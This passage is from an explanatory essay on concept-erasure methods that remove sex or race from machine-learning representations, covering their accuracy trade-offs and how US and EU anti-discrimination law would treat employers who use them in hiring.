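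An overall error rate can hide the problem. A classifier could accept 60% of each group while misclassifying 30% of the women and none of the men. If women were only 10% of the applicants, its overall error rate would be 3%.

Allowing a gap in selection rates between the groups lowers the minimum by the same amount. If the employer accepts a ten-point gap, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20. The limit also depends on what the classifier predicts. If good job performance were equally common among men and women, the minimum error for predicting it would be zero, even though the certificate is not equally common.

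*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) offers accuracy parity, or equal error rates across groups, as an alternative goal. A perfect classifier always satisfies it. Zhao and Gordon showed that making the groups' representations alike also brings the groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups and the outcomes are not too noisy.

They tested this on US census records from 1994, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained a neural network against an adversary that tried to detect sex, and gave the adversary more and more weight:

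| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Closing most of the gap added less than one percentage point of error. The last step added another 3.5 points but only reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates from 0.115 to 0.112.

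The network's errors were far above the theoretical minimum. At a weight of 5, they summed to 0.295, compared with a minimum of 0.197 − 0.032 = 0.165. When a task is this hard, a classifier already makes enough mistakes that equal prediction rates need not add many more. In the certificate example, a reader of the original record identifies every holder correctly, so any errors that equal prediction rates require would be additional.

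### Matching whole distributions

LEACE makes the groups' averages equal, while full independence requires their entire distributions to be equal. LEOPARD, the eraser by Saillenfest and Lemberger, aims at this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It scores the similarity of two representations from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical ones, and computes

MMD² = average similarity among men + average similarity among women − 2 × average similarity between a man and a woman.

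In the earlier example, half the men score 40, half score 60 and every woman scores 50. With a Gaussian similarity ten points wide, scores 10 points apart have a similarity of 0.61, and scores 20 points apart have a similarity of 0.14. The average similarity is then 0.57 among men, 1 among women and 0.61 between the groups, so the formula gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, even though men and women have the same average score. With this kind of similarity, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

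LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes MMD small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the attribute but also more of everything else. The search worked poorly on strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a version of LEACE first.

On the web biographies, neural networks originally predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. With 50 left, both were 54.1%, close to the 53.5% that always guessing the more common gender would score on gender. Removing the last two points of gender accuracy therefore lowered profession accuracy by 11 points. A milder setting that kept 250 dimensions reduced the combined gap in how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same profession from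 0.156 to 0.106, but lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 70.1%.

A projection can only delete directions, so it is an imprecise way to remove a nonlinear pattern. On tweets labelled by dialect as a stand-in for race, the projection method LEOPARD had to reduce the representation to 15 dimensions, and two older nonlinear erasure methods each hid race better and preserved more information about sentiment.

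### Obliviator

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, reshapes the representation with a neural network instead. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC looks for smooth functions of the representation that covary with functions of the attribute, and adds up the squares of those covariances. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n².

K lists how similar each pair of people's representations are, L lists how similar their attributes are, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With suitable similarity measures, it is zero across a whole population only if the representation and the attribute are independent. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is proportional to LEOPARD's MMD².

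Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to produce a new representation with a low HSIC with the attribute. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original representation, with the previous round's and, if available, with the task labels.
2. Among functions of the new representation that do not covary with the attribute, find those most closely related to the information worth keeping. Use their values as the input to the next round.

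The second step makes the useful information easier for the next network to extract. When Akbari and colleagues used one network to do everything in a single pass, accuracy at predicting gender stopped falling before it reached chance.

Obliviator removed the attribute more completely than older erasers on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. After the best older eraser, the attribute could still be predicted with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing from BERT representations fine-tuned on the task, and 8 to 12 points above guessing from ordinary ones. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to roughly the level of guessing in every case, and it preserved more task accuracy when it could use the task labels.

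Its effect on decisions was less consistent. On tweets where the task was to detect whether the author mentioned another user, the average difference between the two dialect groups' prediction rates fell from 0.219 to 0.006. On the biographies, the average difference between genders fell only from 0.020 to 0.015 per profession, although the gap in correct recognition fell from 0.157 to 0.046. If the biography representations had been fully independent of gender, only sampling error would have remained, but the remaining differences add up to about 0.41 over the 28 professions, so the representations still contained information about gender.

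Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly sentiment correlated with dialect in a sample of tweets. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy once race accuracy was 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
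| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of the true dependence. Zhao and Gordon's limit gives another reason why this distortion reduces accuracy. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the share of happy tweets in the most skewed sample differs by 60 percentage points between the dialects, and no classifier could exceed 70% accuracy on that sample after full removal. An eraser cannot distinguish a real association from one the researchers created by choosing which tweets to include, so it removes sentiment along with dialect.

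### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues replace Obliviator's several objectives with two. Their encoder turns a representation into a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from the code and the person's attribute. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(code, attribute),

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder has no need to store it in the code and can use the space for everything else.

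They proved that the code keeps the maximum possible information, H(X | Z), under three conditions:

- The decoder reconstructs every original exactly.
- The code is independent of the attribute in the whole population, and not only in the sample.
- Each representation is a one-to-one combination of the attribute and some other information that is independent of it.

The third condition excludes entanglement. If the other information includes a certificate that men hold more often, that information is not independent of sex, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that a code then cannot perfectly preserve it while perfectly erasing sex. The guarantee also applies only to a code that meets the conditions, and training may not find one.

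Good reconstruction can also overstate how useful a code is to an employer. In the hiring example, a decoder given each applicant's sex could recover every certificate from the three codes, but an employer without that information would misjudge 150 people.

Simai and colleagues tested weaker forms of the third condition in a simulation. Each simulated person had three numbers and an attribute with four possible values, and the researchers varied how strongly the attribute depended on the first number. After erasure, a neural network predicted the attribute only about as well as guessing, no matter how strong the dependence was. The other two numbers, which were unrelated to the attribute, could still be recovered almost perfectly. The first number became harder to recover as the dependence grew, but most of it survived when the dependence was moderate.

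On the biographies, the conditional autoencoder preserved much more profession information than Obliviator did. When gender accuracy on BERT representations was about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% for the conditional autoencoder, which used no profession labels. For Obliviator, it was 61% with those labels and 56% without them.

### Whether the cost comes from the model or the world

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more task performance when it started from the representations of Llama and DeepSeek, which are more capable models than BERT. With profession labels, DeepSeek's task accuracy declined only mildly as accuracy at predicting gender approached chance. They conclude that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and does not necessarily reflect a link in the world.

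Three methods of erasing gender from BERT representations of biographies left accuracy at predicting profession at 56%, 61% and 74%, compared with about 80% before erasure. The data and model were the same each time, so much of the loss under Obliviator, one of the three methods, was avoidable. A trade-off measured with only one method may therefore reflect that method rather than the data or the model.

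The evidence that stronger models lose less is also mixed. With Simai and colleagues' method, profession accuracy fell by six or seven points on BERT and by eight or nine on DeepSeek, at similar levels of gender accuracy. In their tests of Obliviator on DeepSeek, profession accuracy fell from about 85% to roughly 50% to 70%, a larger loss than Akbari and colleagues describe. The two teams used different neural networks to measure what remained, which may explain some of the disagreement.

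*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) distinguishes two trade-offs between utility and fairness. The label-space trade-off comes from the association between the task label and the protected attribute. The data-space trade-off is the best that any model can achieve with the data it is given, such as a set of images. A better model can come closer to the data-space trade-off, but only more informative data can improve on it, and only as far as the label-space trade-off allows.

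In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on the biographies, the differences between men's and women's prediction rates before erasure added up to 0.57 over the 28 professions, so about 28% of one group's predictions would have to change to match the other's. If the true professions differ by the same amount, Zhao and Gordon's argument, which also works for more than two outcomes, implies that full removal would cause errors for at least 13% of people. No model could then exceed about 87% accuracy from a representation that is independent of gender. Classifiers reach only 80% to 85% before erasure, so this limit does not explain the accuracy losses so far, and better models or erasers might reduce them.

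In the certificate example, by contrast, the reading by Akbari and colleagues fails because men hold the certificate more often, whichever model processes their applications. A more capable model might store the certificate and the applicant's first name in separate numbers, which would let an eraser delete the name without affecting the certificate information. But the eraser would still have to corrupt the certificate information to make the result independent of sex, and any resulting score that still distinguished holders from non-holders would have the offset between equally qualified men and women that He and colleagues identified.

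### Success against the readers tried

All these results depend on which classifiers the researchers used to look for the attribute. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested KRaM, one of the older nonlinear erasers, with standard neural networks, and found gender accuracy on the biographies only three points above guessing. Akbari and colleagues tested several older erasers, including KRaM, with deeper networks and support vector machines, and found that even the best one left gender accuracy eight points above guessing. Differences in how the teams ran the erasers may explain some of the gap.

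A single classifier can fail to detect a protected attribute that is still in the representation. In one of Akbari and colleagues' single-pass experiments, neural networks predicted gender no better than guessing, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had already been there, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. Akbari and colleagues use ten classifiers in their main tests, but there is no proof that an eleventh would do no better.

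Simai and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their own method. On the tweets about mentions, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from guessing. A much simpler classifier, which gives each tweet the most common label among its nearest neighbours, reached 57.3%.

They also ran a test that needs no trained reader. It computes HSIC between the codes and the attribute, then shuffles the attribute labels 500 times to estimate how large HSIC would be by chance. With 1,000 tweets at a time, the test never detected a dependence in 20 attempts on either set of tweets. With 5,000, it detected one 13 times on the first set and 10 times on the second. The codes were therefore not fully independent of race, although the test detected dependence in the original BERT representations every time with only 1,000 tweets. The remaining dependence may be too weak to identify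 many individuals, but a recipient with a large release could detect it.

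## Whether an erased system would satisfy the law

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an erased representation. If a case arose, the result would depend on the scores and decisions the system produced after erasure, because discrimination cases are decided on how an organisation treated people and whom it selected. The judge would probably spend little time on whether a neural network could still recover sex from the representation.

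### One employer with two erasers

In this version of the certificate example, the employer hires the 300 highest scorers among the 500 men and 500 women. The certificate still adds 10 points on average, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The employer could erase sex only within each certificate status, so that men and women with the same status have the same distribution of scores. Or it could erase sex outright by making men's and women's overall averages equal, which puts men 3 points below women with the same status.

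| | Erased within certificate status | Erased outright |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 175 | 152 |
| Women hired | 125 | 148 |
| Women's hiring rate divided by men's | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Chance of being hired, man with the certificate | 48% | 43% |
| Chance of being hired, woman with the certificate | 48% | 55% |
| Certificate holders among the 300 hired | 218 | 210 |

Under outright erasure, a rejected man with the certificate could complain that a woman with the same certificate had a better chance. Conditional erasure gives them the same chance, but the employer hires fewer women. If the employer hired strictly by certificate, it would hire 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's would be only 0.50.

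### Whether erasure is disparate treatment

An employer needs to know people's sex to fit either eraser, but not to score a new applicant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, does not forbid employers to hold or analyse this information. The dispute is over whether employers may use it to change how they score people.

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer that takes such a step because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test, before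 giving it, so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Scholars disagree about how far this permission extends to algorithms. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warn that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, so they recommend addressing discrimination during design. *Race-Aware Algorithms* takes the more permissive view that using race to find and remove a model's bias need not be discrimination. An employer that fits an eraser before anyone applies could rely on both arguments, since nobody loses a result they have already earned.

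The formula for LEACE shows why a critic might not accept this. Suppose one number in the representation records the certificate as c (1 or 0), and another records sex as s (1 for men, 0 for women). LEACE replaces the first number with

c − 0.3 (s − 0.5).

Male holders get 0.85 and female holders get 1.15. At 10 points per unit, that difference of 0.30 is the 3-point offset. The formula lowers every man's score and raises every woman's, even though the employer has not looked up any applicant's sex.

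Erasure is very similar to a practice Congress has banned. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex and certain other traits. The ban was aimed at race-norming, which means ranking applicants only against others of their own race. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Ricci*, reasoning that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not discard the test for the same purpose.

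The employer could answer that LEACE applies one formula to everybody, so two people with identical numbers get identical scores. This answer is weak when the numbers identify almost everyone's sex, as they did in the unedited master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied. It is stronger when the numbers identify sex only roughly, but then some people get the offset meant for the other sex. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) examined methods that use the protected attribute in training but not afterwards, and found that they can favour people who resemble the group they are meant to help, at the expense of others in that same group. A woman whose résumé reads like a typical man's could therefore lose points.

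Outright erasure would be even harder to defend under the Trump administration's reading of the law. The fullest statement of that reading is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises other agencies. The Office argues that an employer that adopts even a neutral practice to change the racial balance commits "intentional discrimination against the members of the racial group who are balanced down". It also cites an appeals court decision that extended *Ricci* to sex. An employer that chose LEACE to equalise men's and women's scores would have a weak defence under this rule.

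A court might not adopt the rule. The Office of Legal Counsel cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. That refusal left in place an appeals court ruling in favour of a selective school. The parents who sued had argued that the school's race-neutral admissions policy had a racial purpose.

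*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions, also makes a challenge to the offset more likely. The Court reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The case did not concern Title VII, but this reasoning applies equally well to hiring. A man who sued would not have to meet a higher standard than a woman, because the Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII protects majority and minority groups on the same terms.

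The employer might try to defend the offset as voluntary affirmative action. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a public agency to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. But the agency had treated sex as one consideration without changing anyone's score, and the case was decided before the 1991 ban. On 29 June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Johnson* still stands.

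*Ricci*'s exception would help only in odd circumstances. To have a strong basis in evidence, the employer would need good reason to think its certificate requirement was unlawful, either because the job did not need the certificate or because an equally good alternative existed. It would then do better to drop the requirement than to keep it and offset its effect. If the job does need the certificate, the exception does not apply.

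Conditional erasure is much easier to defend, because its purpose is to give a man and a woman with the same certificate the same chance. It works somewhat like a blind audition, in which musicians play behind a screen, and the Office of Legal Counsel lists blind auditions among presumptively job-related procedures. A man whose score fell would have lost only an advantage over equally qualified women. But this assumes that the certificate captures everything relevant about the two applicants. If male holders also tended to have more experience, a man could reasonably say that erasure had taken away credit for a real qualification.

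### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII also covers neutral practices with unjustified effects. Under the 1991 Act, a case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

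For the first step, lawyers often begin with the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb. A gap below the rule's threshold can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and one above it may not count if it is based on very few people. Courts also commonly ask whether the gap is more than two or three standard deviations from what chance would produce.

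In the example, conditional erasure fails both measures, with a ratio of 0.71 and a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations. Hiring strictly by certificate fails by more, with a ratio of 0.50 and a gap of 9.5 standard deviations. Outright erasure passes both by a wide margin.

The erased system passes only because of how the scores happen to be distributed, and an employer cannot use erasure itself as a defence. Suppose only the certificate affected the scores. After outright erasure, women with the certificate would all score 10, men with it 7, women without it 0 and men without it −3. An employer that hired the top 450 would take all the certificate holders, 300 men and 150 women, just as it would have without erasure. If it hired only people scoring above 8, it would take 150 women and no men.

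A balanced final list would not excuse an unjustified requirement at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black employees failed more often, then promoted enough of the Black employees who passed to offset the difference. The Supreme Court held that those who had failed could still sue. An employer that required a certificate and used a score from an erased system only to rank the remaining applicants would therefore still have to justify requiring the certificate.

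Title VII also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant could use this provision to challenge a neural network trained on erased embeddings without identifying which of its many inputs caused the gap.

### Whether the certificate is a business necessity

The second step matters most for conditional erasure, which leaves the certificate's effect in place, so the employer must justify that effect. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes the traditional test as whether the screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, thinks this test is one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. The Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can meet it with a validation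 study, for example by showing that people who score higher on a test also do better at the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel would ask much less of employers. It argues that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that requirements such as aptitude tests and high-school graduation are presumptively job related. But the employer in *Griggs* lost over a high-school diploma requirement. The Office reads that decision as being about arbitrary barriers that suggest hidden intent to discriminate, rather than rejecting it.

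The two approaches would probably agree on the certificate if its holders did better work, but would differ if the employer had never checked whether they did. Under the Guidelines, an engineer could not safely treat the certificate as legitimate just because a manager said it was. Under the Office's reading, the manager's plausible explanation would usually be enough, so the conditional eraser could preserve the certificate's effect.

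### Erasure as a less discriminatory alternative

An applicant harmed by a model could argue at the third step that the employer should have used an eraser. Outright erasure raises women's hiring rate from 71% of men's to 97%, but the employer hires 210 certificate holders instead of 218. A court would have to decide whether the eraser still serves the employer's needs despite a loss of eight in 300. The Office of Legal Counsel would say it does not, because the office requires an alternative to work just as well, including in its cost, and would give the employer the benefit of any reasonable doubt. An employer could also object that the offset is itself disparate treatment. If the court agreed, it could hardly require the employer to use the offset.

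Some other uses of erasure fit the third step better. For example, Karvonen and Marks's edit narrowed gaps between résumés that differed only in the name, and closing such a gap requires no offset. An applicant would still need evidence that the edited model was as good as the original at finding capable employees, and the experiment did not measure this.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a purely numerical definition of such an algorithm is unreliable when nobody tests the competing models on data held back from training. A model can look accurate and fair on the data used to choose it and then do worse on new people. LEACE has the same weakness, since it makes the groups' averages exactly equal only for the people whose data was used to fit it. The three researchers conclude that the legal definition also needs a standard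 of reasonableness. They find mathematical limits on how efficiently a firm can search for better models, but do not think these limits make searching pointless.

An alternative can change the evidence the employer accepts instead of the model. Suppose the employer also accepted a practical test of the same skills, and 120 women and no men without the certificate passed it. Then 54% of the women and 60% of the men would qualify, a ratio of 0.90. The employer would satisfy the four-fifths rule while treating everyone who had the skills alike. No eraser could achieve this, because the certificate data did not record those 120 women's skills.

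### Who can still bring a US claim

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. After an executive order directed them to stop in April 2025, the EEOC, the Justice Department and the Energy Department withdrew guidance on it by the end of that year (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Much of the change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department issued a rule ending its disparate impact investigations under Title VI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Labor Department has adopted the same reading of Title VI (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*,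 2026), and the Education Department's rule took effect in July without public comment. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The Title VI changes have the greatest practical effect because only the government can enforce the statute's rules on discriminatory effects. As de Kervor and Levine explain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue under them. A hospital or university that takes federal money may therefore face no federal claim over a model's unintended racial effects unless another statute applies.

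Employers are in a different position because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Morenoff (2026) praises the opinion's constitutional analysis but argues that it does not fit Title VII's wording. The Supreme Court could still move toward the Office's view. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), on which the Office relies heavily, the Court read voting law's ban on discriminatory results as covering only cases that strongly suggest intent.

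The Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, may soon be withdrawn. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. Withdrawing them would not end liability, but it would remove the safe harbour for employers who follow the approved validation method. Courts may also keep using the four-fifths rule because it is convenient.

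| Law | What it covers | Federal enforcement of disparate impact in late 2026 | Private claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Abandoned by the EEOC and Justice Department | Available |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Repeal of the housing department's rule proposed | Available |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | Effects test removed by the CFPB | Unsettled; the Supreme Court has never ruled |
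| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Abandoned by several agencies | Not available |

HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its rule on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Removing the rule would leave the details to the courts. In August, HUD still described this as a proposal.

State law remains a separate source of liability. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. A national employer might therefore choose an eraser that federal officials accept and still face a state claim over the result.

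Employers have some reason to worry both about having data on their results and about lacking it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Federal agencies now use statistics on outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to an article in the National Law Review. If an employer tried several erasers and kept the one that produced the most even hiring rates, its records might help it defend against a disparate impact claim by women but support a disparate treatment claim by men.

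### What European courts would allow an employer to justify

European law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a UK rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In the year at issue, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that requirement, and the Court thought those figures alone did not appear to show indirect discrimination. It added that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted over a long period. The gap between the certificate's 60% and 30% is much larger, so an employer that used conditional erasure would probably have to justify requiring the certificate.

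It could probably do so if the certificate mattered for the work. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that an employer may reward training if it can show that the training is important for the employee's specific tasks. The Court also required the employer to prove that its pay system did not discriminate where the system was impossible to understand and women earned less on average. An employer that could not explain an erased score might face a similar burden.

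The European test of justification is also stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, because it requires a rule to be necessary and not merely convenient. If a practical test would work as well as the certificate and exclude fewer women, a court could find the certificate unnecessary.

Outright erasure is harder to defend if a court regards the offset as direct discrimination against men. The employer would then need one of the narrow exceptions, most likely positive action, which lets member states permit some advantages for an under-represented sex.

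The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate individually and could decide in the man's favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one, unless the difference was very large.

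LEACE's offset looks more like the rules that failed. It applies automatically, and it puts a woman ahead of any man with the same certificate status whose score before the offset was less than 3 points higher than hers. It also makes no allowance for individual cases, although an employer could add a human review before the final decision. The main uncertainty is whether a court would see the offset as based on sex when the model reads only a résumé. In the pregnancy and pension-age cases described earlier, the close link between the criterion and sex was decisive. The offset might meet that test if the résumés reveal almost every applicant's sex, but probably not if signs of sex have been thoroughly removed from them.

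### Using protected data to fit an eraser

An engineer cannot fit either eraser without labels, and in the EU the legal difficulty of collecting them depends on the attribute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data on race or ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters, but not to data on sex or age. An employer that wanted to erase sex would need an ordinary legal ground for collecting the labels, such as a legitimate interest, and could collect no more data than it needed.

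The GDPR bans the use of data about race, or about the chest tubes in He and colleagues' X-rays, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but job applicants may feel unable to refuse, so their consent may not be valid. Another covers substantial public interest, but only where a law provides for it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) concluded in *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* that in most circumstances the GDPR prevents organisations from using such data to remove bias from AI systems.

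The EU's AI Act eases this ban. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools, to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems without developing them. Among other conditions, organisations must strictly limit access to the data and its reuse, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

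Several of these conditions would affect the choice of eraser. An organisation may use real sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Karvonen and Marks found their racial directions with synthetic examples, so a regulator might ask an employer why it could not do the same. The deletion rule is a problem because an eraser can fail on new applicants, and testing it on them requires new labels. Keeping the eraser itself is less of a problem, since it stores averages and covariances rather than individual records.

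The permission covers bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Conditional erasure fits it well because it targets differences between people with the same legitimate qualification. Outright erasure also removes differences that the law may allow, so a regulator could find that an employer did not strictly need sensitive data to remove them, even if the employer had met every condition on security and deletion.

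US employers have had more freedom to collect these data, and the Uniform Guidelines require them to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also plans to propose ending that requirement. Lenders are more restricted and might have to fit an eraser to estimates of race based on names and addresses.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

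Two moral standards underlie the legal tests, and they conflict in the certificate example. One is that people with the same qualification should have the same chance, and the other is that men and women should succeed at the same rate. Linear erasers do not fully meet either standard, because they equalise only average scores.

| What the system achieves | Same chance for people with the same certificate status | Same selection rate for men and women |
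|---|---|---|
| Equal averages overall (LEACE) | No | Not guaranteed |
| Equal averages within certificate status (TC-LEACE) | Not guaranteed | No |
| Full independence from sex | No | Yes |
| Full independence within certificate status | Yes | No |

The entries assume that the score helps identify certificate holders. Full independence shows the drawback of equal outcomes most clearly. An employer that accepted only the first of the three codes described earlier would hire every qualified woman and reject half the qualified men. Those men could fairly say that they were not rejected for lacking qualifications.

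Conditional erasure treats certificate holders equally, but if girls had less chance than boys to take the course that leads to the certificate, it would pass the full effect of that disadvantage on to hiring. Someone who thinks employers should help to correct the disadvantage would find the 60% and 30% unfair despite the equal treatment, while someone who thinks the schools are at fault would not.

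The standards stop conflicting if men and women hold the certificate at the same rate, since the offset is then zero. An employer can sometimes close the gap by paying for training or by accepting other evidence of the same skill. These measures cost more than fitting an eraser, but they can raise women's hiring rate without lowering the score of any man who has the certificate.
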